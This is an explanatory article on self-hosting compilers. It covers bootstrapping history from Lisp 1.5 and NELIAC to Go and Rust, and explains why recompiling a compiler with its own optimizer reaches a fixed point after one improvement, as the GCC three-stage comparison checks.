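# Self-hosting compilers and why compiling themselves speeds them up only once

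## What is a self-hosting compiler?

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. A self-hosting compiler is written in the same language that it translates, so it can compile its own source code into a working copy of itself. The idea dates back to at least 1951, when Corrado Böhm designed a programming language for his doctoral thesis at ETH Zürich and wrote its compiler in that same language, according to *Gems of Corrado Böhm* (Barendregt, 2018). Self-hosting is also common. GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, which many people use for C and C++, routinely compiles itself as part of its build.

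### Compilers, interpreters and optimizers

Programmers can run source code using either a compiler or an interpreter. A compiler translates the whole program and saves the result in a file, the binary, which the user can then run repeatedly. An interpreter executes the source code directly, without saving a translation. Interpreters are simpler to write, but programs run more slowly on them because they decode the program again every time it runs.

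The distinction between compilers and interpreters is not sharp. CPython, the usual implementation of Python, converts a program into a compact intermediate code and then interprets that code. By the definitions in *A Map of the Territory*, a chapter of *Crafting Interpreters*, a textbook on building programming languages, CPython is an interpreter that contains a compiler. Some compilers translate one programming language into another, but the ones that matter here emit machine code for a particular family of processors. A binary for the x86 chips found in many desktop computers will not run on the ARM chips found in most phones.

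The same chapter has a one-line program that is enough to show what happens inside a compiler. It works out the area of a coin from its diameter:

```
pennyArea = 3.14159 * (0.75 / 2) * (0.75 / 2);
```

The compiler first cuts this text into sixteen words and symbols. It arranges them in a tree that records which numbers divide or multiply which, and it checks that the names refer to something. At that point it has a representation of what the line computes, and it can look for a cheaper way to compute the same thing. Here the search is short, because every number is already in the text:

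```
pennyArea = 0.4417860938;
```

Compiler writers call this constant folding, and the part of a compiler that does it is the optimizer. (The printed figure is rounded.) The last phase writes machine code for what the optimizer leaves. The compiler has done two divisions and two multiplications once, during translation, so the finished program doesn't have to do them. If the line is in a loop that repeats a million times, each run of the program does four million fewer operations.

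LLVM's *Kaleidoscope*, a tutorial for a widely used toolkit of compiler parts, gives a slightly harder example. A function takes a number x and multiplies 1+2+x by x+(1+2), which as written requires four additions and a multiplication. Constant folding replaces each 1+2 with 3, leaving two additions and the multiplication. The optimizer then puts the two sums into the same form and combines them, so the program computes x+3 once and squares it. The optimizer can't compute the remaining addition and multiplication in advance because x is unknown until the program runs.

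In both examples the program gives the same answers as before, and this is a condition on all optimization. Barendregt writes it as an equation. If p is a program and C(p) is its translation, then

```
meaning of C(p)  =  meaning of p
```

where the meaning of a program is the function from inputs to outputs that it computes. An optimizer may choose any program that computes the same function, and it has no business choosing one that computes another. The coin program uses a value of pi that stops after five decimal places. A programmer might well want to correct that. The optimizer keeps it.

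### Three languages and the T-diagram

A compiler involves three languages: the one it reads, the one it emits, and the one it is written in. It is self-hosting exactly when the first and third are the same. The language a compiler is written in is easy to forget because users don't see it. Someone who compiles an OCaml program cannot tell from the resulting binary whether the compiler was written in OCaml, C or another language.

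Teachers of the subject keep track of the three with a T-diagram, also known as a tombstone diagram. The left arm of the T holds the source language, the right arm the target language, and the foot the language of implementation. This one shows a compiler that turns OCaml into x86 machine code and is itself a C program, an example from Wickerson and Brunet (2020), in *Pearl*:

```
+-----------------------+
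|  OCaml    -->    x86  |
+-------+       +-------+
        |   C   |
        +-------+
```

The drawings come from UNCOL, a 1950s project to create a single universal language between all programming languages and all machines, whose members needed pictures to show how the pieces would fit. Bratman (1961) gave the pictures their T shape in a one-page note, *An alternate form of the "UNCOL diagram"*. Earley and Sturgis (1970), in *A Formalism for Translator Interactions*, found his notation the most readable of four earlier ones, which they took to be equivalent, and extended it. They added boxes for interpreters and triangles for physical machines, and gave the first proof that the rules for fitting the shapes together correspond to things a real computer can do.

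The most important of those rules concerns a compiler that is itself the input to a compiler. The OCaml compiler in the drawing cannot run as it stands, because it is a C program and processors do not execute C. A C compiler has to translate it first. On paper, one places a second T so that its left arm touches the foot of the first:

| | Reads | Emits | Written in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler to translate | OCaml | x86 | C |
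| Compiler that translates it | C | x86 | x86 |
| Result | OCaml | x86 | x86 |

The resulting compiler has the same source and target languages as the first, but it is now in x86 instead of C, so a processor can run it. The step is legal because the C at the foot of the first T matches the C on the left arm of the second. The two compilers' target languages need not match. Wickerson and Brunet complain, with some reason, that the drawing hides this, because the two shapes touch along two edges and only one of those contacts matters.

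Now put C in place of OCaml. The first compiler reads C, emits x86 code and is written in C, so it is self-hosting:

| | Reads | Emits | Written in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosting compiler, as source | C | x86 | C |
| Compiler that translates it | C | x86 | x86 |
| Result | C | x86 | x86 |

The second and third rows are identical, so the result can replace the compiler that made it and translate the same source again. Earley and Sturgis give a historical example that starts with an interpreter. The Lisp 1.5 compiler was written in Lisp, and its makers first ran it under the Lisp interpreter. They then gave it its own source code, and it produced a machine-code version of itself.

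Two compilers with identical rows can differ in speed, because the three labels don't describe it. Both may read C, emit x86 code and consist of x86 code, while one takes twice as long to compile a program as the other, or emits programs that take twice as long to run.

### Compile time and the run time of the output

A "faster compiler" can mean either of two things. Compile time is how long the compiler takes to translate a program. The run time of the output is how long the translated program takes when somebody uses it. Barendregt separates them by giving the compiler two symbols where most people would use one. The capital C, as before, stands for the translation considered as a function, a fixed pairing of each source program p with the machine code C(p). The small c stands for the compiler itself, a concrete program that works out C(p) step by step. To get from a source program p and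 some input x to an answer, a computer goes through two computations in order:

```
run c on p       gives  C(p)         (compile time)
run C(p) on x    gives  the answer   (run time of the output)
```

On this account, a compiler is fast if the first line is quick, and it produces efficient code if the second line is quick. The efficiency of the code depends only on C, so any two compilers that emit the same machine code for every program produce equally efficient code. The compiler's speed is a property of c, since two programs can compute the same C at very different speeds.

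Wickerson and Brunet illustrate the same distinction with the command `sleep()`, which makes a program pause. If a compiler inserts needless `sleep()` commands into the programs it emits, those programs will be slow, and the compiler is badly targeted. If the needless commands are in the compiler's own source code, its users wait longer for each translation, but the programs they get are no slower, and the compiler is only badly implemented. A compiler can have either fault without the other.

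Professionals also confuse a compiler's own performance with that of the programs it compiles. In *Performance metrics don't distinguish between compile-time and runtime metrics*, an entry in the main Haskell compiler's issue tracker, a developer pointed out that the project's test reports gave a figure for memory use without showing whether the compiler or the compiled program had used the memory. The community around Rust, another language with a self-hosting compiler, measures the two separately. Arewefastyet, a site that tracks the Rust compiler's speed over time, at one time described recent releases as 25 to 30 percent faster than those of a year before. According to the site, that figure refers to compile time, so it could be true even if no Rust program ran any faster. The compiler's developers needed a second set of measurements for the speed of compiled programs. Kobzol (2023),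 in *rustc runtime benchmarks*, set out the aims of timing compiled programs automatically after every change to the compiler and of using realistic code, larger than the one-line snippets common in such tests.

The optimizer is meant to reduce run time, but it usually increases compile time, because looking for faster equivalent code takes time. GCC's Ada compiler, for example, compiles fastest with optimization off, which is the default, but the programs it produces are, according to GCC's *Optimization Levels*, considerably larger and slower. At `-O2` it applies its full range of analyses and takes the longest. The trade-off varies by program and machine, so *Optimization Levels* advises users to experiment. Most people accept the longer compile time because, as Wickerson and Brunet explain, a programmer compiles a program once, and its users may run it many thousands of times.

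When a compiler's input is the source code of a compiler, its output is also a compiler, and the run time of that output is the compile time of everything it later translates. In Wickerson and Brunet's terms, a compiler will be well implemented if the compiler that translated it was well targeted. An optimizer's work adds to compile time, but the optimizer can also shorten compile time if someone runs the compiler's own source code through it. With a self-hosting compiler, this takes no extra tools, since the optimizer and the source code it should improve are parts of the same project.

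### The puzzle

Compiling a self-hosting compiler with its own new optimizer speeds it up only once. Suppose the optimizer takes a tenth off the running time of every program it compiles. The compiler is a program, so compiling it with the new optimizer takes a tenth off its running time too. If each further round took off another tenth, the compiler would need 81 percent of its original time after two rounds, about 73 percent after three, and less than 10 percent after twenty-two. Every compiler project would already have done this, because it would take only machine time and no new ideas.

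A self-hosting compiler can compile its own source code, but doing so repeatedly does not keep making it faster. Every recompilation starts from the same source code rather than from the previous binary, and optimization makes a compiler run faster without changing its output. The first compiler binary that a new optimizer produces is therefore already as fast as that optimizer can make it, and recompiling again produces an identical binary.

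According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, the standard build compiles the compiler three times in succession. The second and third results should be the same, and the developers use this as a test. If the results differ, they assume something is broken.

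## How does a compiler come to compile itself?

The first compiler for a new language cannot compile itself, because nothing yet exists that can translate code written in that language. Go, a programming language from Google, therefore started with a compiler written in C. Cox (2013), one of Go's developers, explained that at first there was no Go to write a compiler in. Once the language existed, it kept changing in ways that would have broken a compiler written in it.

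Every way around the problem starts with a translator that already works, either a seed compiler or an interpreter. Programmers call the steps from this translator to a self-hosting compiler bootstrapping, after the phrase about pulling oneself up by one's own bootstraps. Unlike the feat in the phrase, bootstrapping a compiler is possible, because the existing translator does the first translation.

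### Getting a first version to run

The simplest method is to write the first compiler in an older language that already has a compiler. Rust's first compiler, for example, was written in OCaml. Its developers then wrote a second compiler in Rust and used the first to compile it. They had to write a compiler twice, but the first version can be rough because it only has to translate the second correctly, and only the developers need to use it.

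If the new language has an interpreter, one compiler is enough, because it can run under the interpreter, slowly, as soon as it is written. Timothy Hart and Michael Levin of MIT used this method for the Lisp 1.5 compiler, the example that Earley and Sturgis gave. Olsen, in *The First Lisp Compiler*, dates their work to around 1961; others give 1962. The compiler took more than five minutes to compile itself on an IBM 7090. It compiled one function at a time, replacing each definition with machine code as it finished, so most of the compiler was still running under the interpreter for most of that time. Hart and Levin then punched the result onto cards, so the slow run did not have to be repeated. They expected a compiled function to run about 40 times as fast as an interpreted one, a gap that Olsen attributes partly to an inefficient interpreter.

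Hart and Levin described their compiler as the first to compile itself by running under an interpreter. Other compilers had already translated themselves by other means, and Olsen mentions that Donald Knuth's RUNCIBLE may have been the first to do so under an interpreter. An unsigned memo from the early Lisp project, *The Compiler in LISP* (1959), had already proposed that "version A" of a compiler should run under the interpreter and compile "version B".

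A person can also do the translating. Niklaus Wirth's group at ETH Zürich wrote a Pascal compiler in Pascal around 1970, before any computer could run a Pascal program, and one member translated it by hand into a lower-level language that their machine could already handle. Many years later, Cox considered translating Go's compiler by hand but decided against it, expecting the tedium to cause subtle mistakes that would be hard to find.

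All these methods take less work if the first compiler handles only a small part of the language. Developers can then use that part to write a compiler for a larger part, and so on. LISP 2, a 1960s successor to Lisp, was built this way. Kameny writes in *Implementation of LISP 2* that the bootstrap produced first an assembler, then the assembler with an intermediate language, and then the full language.

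### A bootstrap worked in full

*Machine Independence in Compiling* (Huskey, 1962) sketches a starting language that is close to the minimum. It is ALGOL, an international language for scientific computing, without multiplication, division or parentheses. All variables hold whole numbers, and procedures take no arguments and cannot call themselves. Because a compiler has to process text, Huskey added an operator for joining characters and another for taking the first character of a string.

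Suppose a programmer starts with a subset like that, L0, and wants to extend it to a larger language, L1, which adds multiplication and parentheses. The computer has an x86 processor and a working C compiler. In the drawings below, the T on the left is source code the programmer wrote, the T in the middle is the binary that runs, and the T on the right is the binary it produces.

The programmer first writes a compiler for L0 in C. The C compiler runs, reads this source, and emits binary 0.

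```
+-----------------------+       +-----------------------+
|   L0      -->    x86  |       |   L0      -->    x86  |
+-------+       +-------+-------+-------+       +-------+
        |   C   |   C       -->    x86  |  x86  |
        +-------+-------+       +-------+-------+
                        |  x86  |
                        +-------+
```

Binary 0 can translate any program in L0. It cannot translate its own source, which is in C.

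Next the programmer writes the same compiler again, this time in L0. Binary 0 runs, reads the new source, and emits binary 1.

```
+-----------------------+       +-----------------------+
|   L0      -->    x86  |       |   L0      -->    x86  |
+-------+       +-------+-------+-------+       +-------+
        |   L0  |   L0      -->    x86  |  x86  |
        +-------+-------+       +-------+-------+
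                        |  x86  |
                        +-------+
```

The compiler is now self-hosting, because binary 1 can translate the source it came from. The programmer no longer needs the C version or the C compiler. Binary 0 and binary 1 accept the same programs, but they probably consist of different instructions, because the C compiler chose the instructions in binary 0, and binary 0 chose those in binary 1 using the programmer's rules.

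The programmer could recompile binary 1's source with binary 1 any number of times and still get a compiler for L0 that stops with an error at the first multiplication sign. To get to L1, the programmer has to write code that recognises a multiplication sign and emits the instructions for it. That code has to be in L0, because binary 1 is the only compiler available to translate it. If the compiler itself has to calculate four times n, for example to find the nth entry in a table, the programmer must write `n + n + n + n`. Binary 1 then compiles the extended source into binary 2.

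```
+-----------------------+       +-----------------------+
|   L1      -->    x86  |       |   L1      -->    x86  |
+-------+       +-------+-------+-------+       +-------+
        |   L0  |   L0      -->    x86  |  x86  |
        +-------+-------+       +-------+-------+
                        |  x86  |
                        +-------+
```

Binary 2 accepts multiplication, so the programmer can go back to the source and replace `n + n + n + n` with `4 * n`. The source is now written in L1, and binary 2 compiles it into binary 3. Binary 1 can no longer build the current version because it does not accept multiplication.

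A still larger language, L2, takes another two rounds of the same kind. Every binary in this table emits x86 code:

| The programmer writes a compiler for | In the language | Binary that translates it | Binary that comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | C | the C compiler | binary 0, reads L0 |
| L0 | L0 | binary 0 | binary 1, reads L0 |
| L1 | L0 | binary 1 | binary 2, reads L1 |
| L1 | L1 | binary 2 | binary 3, reads L1 |
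| L2 | L1 | binary 3 | binary 4, reads L2 |
| L2 | L2 | binary 4 | binary 5, reads L2 |

In every row, the language in the last column is the same as the language in the first. A new compiler accepts the language its source code describes, and the binary that compiles that source doesn't extend the language. The language grew twice after the compiler became self-hosting, both times because a person wrote code for a feature the previous version lacked.

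### Compiling on one machine for another

A compiler that works on one computer can also be used to produce a compiler for a different computer. NELIAC, an early compiler, spread this way. The U.S. Navy Electronics Laboratory in San Diego developed it in 1958 for a dialect of ALGOL. Huskey, who took part, wrote that its source had always been in NELIAC's own language. This made it easy to revise, and the punched cards that held the compiler also served as its up-to-date documentation. He did not explain what had translated the first version. Something other than NELIAC must have done so, and *A NELIAC-generated 7090-1401 compiler* (1961) attributes every NELIAC system "but the first" to a bootstrap process.

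Masterson (1960), in *Compilation for two computers with NELIAC*, described the move from a Univac computer called the COUNTESS to a CDC 1604. The 1604 could not run COUNTESS programs, so copying the binary across would have been useless. The developers instead compiled NELIAC twice:

| | Reads | Emits code for | Runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing compiler | NELIAC | COUNTESS | COUNTESS |
| After the first compilation | NELIAC | 1604 | COUNTESS |
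| After the second compilation | NELIAC | 1604 | 1604 |

Before the first compilation, a programmer has to change the part of the compiler's source that picks machine instructions, so that it picks instructions for the 1604. The existing compiler can only emit COUNTESS code, so it turns the changed source into a COUNTESS program that emits 1604 code. Programmers now call this a cross-compiler. When the cross-compiler translates the same source, it produces a compiler that runs on the 1604.

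According to Masterson, all three versions of NELIAC accepted essentially the same language, so compiling itself twice had not extended what it could compile. The versions differed in the machine code they emitted, and people had to supply that change. Huskey estimated that setting NELIAC up on a new computer took up to six man-months of work. The Datatron 220 was especially awkward because it worked in decimal digits and gave programs no access to single bits, whereas the original machine, the M-460, was purely binary. Moving the compiler to the Datatron took some work by hand.

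Huskey designed his small ALGOL subset to cut this labour. The language was simple enough that the compiler could choose machine instructions by looking them up in a table, so a programmer could adapt it to a new computer by replacing the tables. Programmers would still have to write the procedures for reading and writing a line of text by hand for each machine. Huskey presented this as work in progress and gave no figure for how much effort it saved. He listed Niklaus Wirth, who designed Pascal some years later, among the students working on it.

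### From C-Scheme to Chez Scheme

Chez Scheme, a compiler for the Lisp dialect Scheme, followed a chain of earlier systems that its author, R. Kent Dybvig, had also worked on. According to *The Development of Chez Scheme* (Dybvig, 2006), he and a colleague wrote a Scheme interpreter in 1981 for a small processor called the Z80, using assembly language, the readable form of machine code. In 1982 he started another system, C-Scheme, and used the Z80 interpreter to bootstrap one part of it, a Scheme program that rewrote its input into a simpler form. He then wrote the Chez Scheme compiler in Scheme and bootstrapped it with C-Scheme. He finished version 1 at the end of 1984 and released it in 1985.

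Dybvig wanted a new compiler because C-Scheme was too slow for a simulator he was writing for his research. He measured C-Scheme and found that it spent most of its time looking up variables and setting up procedure calls. He concluded that the usual way of implementing Scheme was wrong because it sped up rare operations by slowing down common ones, and he worked out a different way to store variables and calls. C-Scheme could translate the compiler that contained this design, but Dybvig arrived at the design through his measurements and a good deal of reading, including a book on the implementation of ALGOL 60.

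### How Go's developers replaced the C

Go's compiler was still written in C years after the language came into general use. It was a large program when its developers decided to move it to Go. Cox counted over 60,000 lines of C in 2013, and *Go, from C to Go* (Cox, 2014) puts the figure at more than 80,000.

Cox wrote a program to translate the old compiler from C into Go. He thought it would be foolish to write a new compiler from scratch, because the old one compiled Go correctly, or nearly so, and contained about ten man-years of work, much of it on subtle cases that a new compiler would get wrong again. The translator only had to handle the C in this compiler, which made little use of the features that have no equivalent in Go. *Go in Go* (Pike, 2015) describes the procedure. The developers ran the translator, compiled the resulting Go code, used the new compiler on test programs, compared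 the machine code it produced with the old compiler's, and fixed the translator wherever the two differed. They also wrote rules for things that C leaves unstated, such as that a certain field only holds true or false. They considered the translation finished when the two compilers' output matched bit for bit.

This test is a strong check on the translation, but it doesn't measure speed. In Barendregt's notation, the developers had kept C, the function from programs to machine code, and replaced c, the program that computes it. The new compiler was at first about ten times slower than the old one, because it was C-language code in Go syntax and used Go badly. By May 2015, according to Pike, they had recovered most of the loss by measuring the compiler and rewriting the slow parts, some by hand and some with further tools.

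Go 1.5, released in 2015, was the first version with no C in its compiler. Building it from source requires Go 1.4, whose compiler was still written in C (Cox, 2015, *Go 1.5 Bootstrap Plan*). Go 1.4 compiles the new compiler, which then compiles itself once before building the rest of the system.

### Why teams do it

One common argument is that a compiler is a demanding test of the language it is written in. InfoQ's *Google Aims at Bootstrapping Go 1.5* (2015) lists this first among the advantages of bootstrapping. Wirth went further, arguing that it is presumptuous to define a language without the experience of building its compiler. In *Compiler Construction*, Mössenböck, who worked with Wirth for several years, counts writing the compiler in its own language among Wirth's guiding principles. Mössenböck says this proves that the language is powerful enough, and that the compiler itself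 becomes faster when the code it generates improves.

The Go developers were less persuaded by the first argument, and Pike said outright that they were not moving the compiler for validation. That was reasonable for Go, because the language's definition had been stable for some time and a test had little left to change. Go's compiler also worked mostly on trees and linked lists, and Go's designers had not meant the language mainly for writing compilers. Success with one large program of this kind is decent evidence about similar programs, but weaker evidence about the servers and network tools that many people write in Go. The test is more useful for a language that is still changing, as Wirth's were when he wrote compilers for them.

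The Go developers decided to move their compiler from C to Go to make it easier to maintain. Anyone who works on a Go compiler has to understand Go, and if the compiler is written in C, they have to be good at C as well. Cox saw no reason to keep requiring both. Pike hoped that needing only one language would bring in more contributors.

Blair's *Structure of Lisp Compiler* recounts that Robert Brayton began the first Lisp compiler in 1957, in assembly language, and had it working by 1960. During the same period Klim Maling wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp, which the project apparently dropped on the argument that Brayton's would obviously be faster. Brayton then left MIT, his compiler became hard to maintain, and Hart and Levin's compiler, written in Lisp, replaced it. The argument against Maling's compiler looks weak in hindsight, because a Lisp compiler written in Lisp can compile itself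 and then no longer needs to run under an interpreter. Maling's compiler might still have been slower than good handwritten assembly code, but people other than its author could have changed it more easily. *The Compiler in LISP* gave ease of change as the reason for avoiding assembly language in 1959.

A more recent case is Racket, another descendant of Lisp, which once depended on about 200,000 lines of C. Its developers moved parts of it from C and C++ to Racket in 2010 and 2016. In *Rebuilding Racket on Chez Scheme*, Flatt, Derici and colleagues (2019) report that, "unsurprisingly", those parts became easier to maintain and modify. This is their judgement from working on both versions, and they give no measurements for it.

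### The chain of older versions

Once a compiler is self-hosting, its latest source code is no longer enough to build it. In the worked example, someone with only a C compiler and the latest source, which is written in L2, cannot build the compiler. They also need either binary 4 or all the earlier sources, which they would have to build in order from the top of the table.

Under Cox's first plan for Go, each version of the compiler would have to compile with the one before it. A new user would build the last version written in C, use it to build the next, and so on up to the current one. A script could automate this, but Cox saw that it "scales poorly over time", since every release adds another compiler to build. He considered having the compiler translate itself into C and storing the result with the source code, so that anyone with a C compiler could start from there.

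In 2015, Cox planned to keep Go 1.4 as the seed for as long as possible, so that each later version could be built directly from it. The compiler's developers therefore had to avoid later additions to Go in the compiler itself, or keep code that used them out of the first build. According to a note added to the plan in 2023, later versions of Go need newer seeds. Cox also expected it to become slightly harder to bring Go to a new kind of machine. Developers had to cross-compile test programs on a machine that already had Go and copy them over, much as the NELIAC developers had done, because they could no longer build the compiler on the new machine with a C compiler and fix whatever failed.

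Rust's developers use newer language features in the compiler and accept a longer chain of builds as a result. Each version is written to compile with the release just before it, which the build script downloads as a ready-made binary. This is convenient but requires trusting a binary that someone else made, and some projects do a great deal of work to rebuild everything from a seed small enough for a person to check. Without a separate Rust compiler, anyone starting again from the original compiler, written in OCaml, would have to build the versions in between, in order.

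## What happens when a compiler compiles itself again and again?

The seed compiler turns a new compiler's source into stage 1, and stage 1 turns the same source into stage 2. Compiling the source again with stage 2 produces a stage 3 that matches stage 2 bit for bit, as does every later stage.

### GCC's three stages

People who build GCC from source on an ordinary computer get three copies of the compiler, although they only need one. They must already have some compiler installed, which GCC's developers customarily call stage 0. It is the seed. According to GCC's manual, the default build then runs like this:

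| Binary | What compiles it | What the build uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | the installed compiler | compiling stage 2 |
| Stage 2 | stage 1 | compiling stage 3 |
| Stage 3 | stage 2 | comparison with stage 2, then compiling the libraries that users' programs need |

The installed compiler may be an old version of GCC or a different compiler. The stage 1 and stage 2 files differ because different compilers generated their instructions, as with binary 0 and binary 1 in the worked bootstrap.

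Stage 1 and stage 2 should nevertheless behave alike, because both are compiled from the same source. Given the same program, they should produce the same machine code, even if one takes longer. The build uses both to compile GCC. Stage 1 produces stage 2 and stage 2 produces stage 3, so stages 2 and 3 should match.

The build compares stages 2 and 3 one object file at a time. An object file holds the machine code for a single source file, and a program called the linker later joins these files into a binary. When the comparison succeeds, the build log contains the lines "Comparing stages 2 and 3" and "Comparison successful." A developer posted these lines in *Is compare no longer enabled by default?* (2007) to reassure a colleague, H. J. Lu, who believed that the standard build no longer made the comparison and thought this was a very bad idea.

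The three rounds differ slightly. Stage 1 usually handles only the languages GCC is written in, since it has nothing else to compile. On many systems, the build also leaves debug information, which connects machine code to lines of source, out of stage 2 but includes it in stage 3. The build strips this information from stage 3 before comparing the two. As GCC's installation guide explains, the comparison therefore also checks that asking for debug information doesn't change the compiled code.

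### The same pattern in Go and Rust

Go is built the same way. A toolchain is a compiler with its linker and other tools, and Cox (2023), in *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains*, calls the three results toolchain1, toolchain2 and toolchain3. The seed for Go 1.21 was Go 1.17. According to Cox, toolchain1 and toolchain2 are certain to differ because different compilers made them, but toolchain2 and toolchain3 should be identical.

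Go's developers had a practical reason to want each rebuild to produce the same compiler. Since version 1.10, Go's build tool has checked whether a piece of compiled code is up to date by taking a fingerprint of everything that went into it, including the compiler. If each rebuild had produced a slightly different compiler, all the earlier results would have looked stale each time, and the process would never have finished.

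In Rust's build, stage 0 is the ready-made compiler that the script downloads, and stage 2 is the one that users get. Stage 3 is optional, and *What Bootstrapping does*, a chapter of the guide for people who work on the compiler, calls it the "same-result test". Building even two stages takes a long time, so developers usually stop at stage 1 for everyday work. The build also saves time by assuming a fixed point. Stage 2 needs a copy of Rust's standard library, and the build reuses the copy that stage 1 compiled, on the assumption that stage 2 would produce the same one. This works only if the library is for the kind of machine doing the build. For any other kind, stage 2 has to compile the library itself.

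GNU Prolog, a compiler for the logic programming language Prolog, makes the comparison earlier in the process. Its developers distribute the compiler in an intermediate code as well as in Prolog, so people can build it without a Prolog system. According to *On the Implementation of GNU Prolog* (2010), a new version should "hit a fixpoint", meaning that when the compiler compiles its own source, it produces the same intermediate code it was built from. The build checks this automatically.

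### Why stage 3 equals stage 2

Write S for the compiler's source, B0 for the seed, and B(S) for the file that a compiler binary B produces when it translates S. C is again Barendregt's symbol for the translation as a function. S specifies C, in the sense that anyone who followed S faithfully on a program p would end up with C(p). Then:

```
B1 = B0(S)                     so B1 computes C
B2 = B1(S) = C(S)              so B2 computes C
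B3 = B2(S) = C(S) = B2
```

In the first line, the seed translates S into stage 1. A correct translation keeps the meaning of a program, and the meaning of S is the function C, so stage 1 computes C whichever instructions the seed generated.

In the second line, B2 = B1(S) is the definition of stage 2, and B1(S) = C(S) because stage 1 computes C for every program, including S. Stage 2 is therefore the machine code that the new compiler's rules assign to its own source, and it doesn't depend on the seed, B0. If C is a correct translation, C(S) means the same as S, so stage 2 also computes C.

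The third line applies the same step again. Stage 2 computes C, so it turns S into C(S), which is stage 2 itself. Every later round gives the same result: B4 = B3(S) = B2(S) = B3.

In a toy example, the language has a command `double n`, and the processor can double a number with `MUL n 2`, which multiplies n by 2, or `ADD n n`, which adds n to itself. The seed compiler always outputs `MUL n 2`. A programmer writes a new compiler, S, whose only visible change is that it outputs `ADD n n` instead. S also uses `double n` in its own source code, to find its place in a table.

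| Binary | Made by | Instruction it uses to double its own number | Instruction it writes for `double n` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | seed | `MUL n 2` | `ADD n n` |
| Stage 2 | stage 1 | `ADD n n` | `ADD n n` |
| Stage 3 | stage 2 | `ADD n n` | `ADD n n` |

A compiler's source determines what code it generates, so stage 1 already applies the new rule. But the seed generated stage 1's own machine code, so the new instruction doesn't appear in the compiler itself until stage 2, which stage 1 compiles. Stage 3 is identical to stage 2 because stages 1 and 2 generate the same code. If adding is faster than multiplying on this processor, stage 2 runs faster than stage 1, and stage 3 runs at the same speed as stage 2. If the seed had used a third way of doubling, stage 1's machine code would be different, but stage 2's would be the same.

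Someone on GCC's help list asked whether three ordinary builds in a row, each using the compiler from the last, would do the same job as the standard three-stage build. The reply, in *Is configure (with bootstrap) same as configuring in three build directories*, was that the third build would be "completely redundant", because nothing would compare its result with the second. The proof above shows that this is right, since a third build can help people check the compiler but can't improve it.

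Goerigk gave a formal version of the result in 1999 and credited the test to *Compilerbau*, a 1986 textbook by Wirth. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), a dissertation on compiler security, restates his theorem with its conditions. Two of them are mundane, that every compilation finishes and that the hardware works. The others do more of the work:

- The seed translates S correctly.
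- S describes a correct translation, at least for S itself. Otherwise stage 2 might not compute C.
- The compiler is deterministic: it gives the same output whenever it gets the same input.

Treating C as a function of the source program also assumes that the output does not depend on the machine that does the compiling or on anything the language leaves undefined.

The text of S can vary slightly between rounds. Rust's build includes or omits some passages of the source depending on whether the downloaded compiler or stage 1 is compiling them, because the downloaded compiler is older and lacks some newer features. The proof still holds if both variants specify the same C.

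### What makes the comparison fail

In *GCC 4.9.x build bootstrap comparison differences*, a programmer who was building several versions of GCC with one script posted the log of a failed build. The log contains warnings about two checksum files, which normally differ between stages and don't stop the build. After these come the message "Bootstrap comparison failure!" and the name of another object file, whose difference did stop the build. Versions 5 and 6 had built correctly with the same script. A log like this shows which file differs but not the cause. When another builder asked how to trace such a failure on Apple's Darwin system, Edelsohn (2001), in *bootstrap failure on darwin, compare stages*, told him to start by disassembling the object files, which turns their machine code back into readable instructions.

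Often the cause is harmless. A compiler that writes the current time into its output produces a different file on each run, even if every file is correct. Cox calls the time the most common "unintentional input" to builds in general. Go's downloadable archives used to record when the build had created each file. The developers now store a fixed date with the source code and use that instead.

File locations cause the same trouble, because debug information records where the source was. In *Object files know where they're built?!?*, Nerode (2003) hit this problem while trying a different way of building stage 1, and got a clean comparison once he stripped the debug information. GCC's standard build avoids the problem by renaming directories so that each stage is in a directory of the same name while the build compiles it.

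A compiler can also be non-deterministic by accident. Go programs visit the entries of a map, a kind of lookup table, in random order. If the compiler writes its output in that order, two runs on the same source can give different files. The same can happen if a compiler does several jobs at once and writes the results as they finish, or if it sorts items by memory address, since many operating systems load a program at a different address each time. Go's developers had to find every list whose order could vary and sort it by something that stays the same between runs before using it.

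Ties are harder to deal with, because Go's sorting library may put two equal items in either order and both orders are correct. Suppose the linker sorts symbols by size and two have the same size. Toolchain1 contains the old Go version's sorting code, and toolchain2 contains the new version's. If they break the tie differently, the toolchains they build, toolchain2 and toolchain3, will differ. A fourth toolchain would match the third, because every toolchain from toolchain2 on contains the new sorting code. Cox's team first considered ensuring that no two items ever counted as equal, but found this too hard to enforce everywhere. They instead copied the new sorting library into the source that the seed compiles, so that every stage breaks ties the same way. They later did the same for a compression library and others.

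Undefined behaviour can keep a compiler from ever reaching a fixed point. The C language doesn't define the effect of some mistakes, such as reading a variable before storing anything in it, so two correct compilers may turn the same faulty line into programs that act differently. Suppose the toy compiler's source contains such a mistake. It reads a memory cell before storing anything there, then writes `ADD n n` if it finds 0 and `MUL n 2` if it finds 1. Suppose also that a compiler whose own code doubles with `MUL` happens to leave 0 in the cell, and one whose code uses `ADD` leaves 1. Stage 1 uses `MUL`, so it writes `ADD` into stage 2. Stage 2 then writes `MUL` into stage 3, which makes stage 3 identical to stage 1. Each recompilation will switch between these two versions until someone corrects the source.

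S can also lose its single meaning through arithmetic on the host machine, the one doing the compiling. An optimizer that folds constants does arithmetic while it compiles, as in the coin program, and the last digits of a fraction can depend on how the machine rounds. On older x86 chips, they could also depend on which instructions the seed had generated, because some instructions kept extra digits in intermediate results and others didn't. Doing the compiler's arithmetic in software removes the dependence. According to GCC's installation guide, a few systems need special settings to complete the bootstrap, such as `-msoft-float`, which replaces the processor's floating-point instructions with software.

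The test is meant to catch real mistranslations. According to the GCC guide, a mismatch normally means that stage 2 has compiled GCC incorrectly, a potentially serious bug that builders should investigate and report. The seed can also be at fault. In *bootstrap4 with 2.95.3*, Jarc (2002) used GCC 3.1.1 to build the older version 2.95.3 and got differences in three object files. He installed the result anyway and used it as the seed for a second attempt, which passed the comparison. He concluded that 3.1.1 had probably mistranslated 2.95.3. That is a reasonable guess, though the same differences could have appeared if the two versions had chosen differently between equally ranked options. The guide suggests a similar remedy for a bad seed, `make bootstrap4`, which adds another stage in which the error can disappear.

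Not every mismatch is a bug in the code the compiler generates. Thimm (2007), in *Bootstrap comparison failure between stage2/3 but no objdump differences*, reported a build of GCC 3.4.3 in which many object files differed, although objdump, which prints the contents of object files, showed no difference. On a few systems object files always appear different, and the guide recommends turning off the comparison there.

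### The same compiler from different machines

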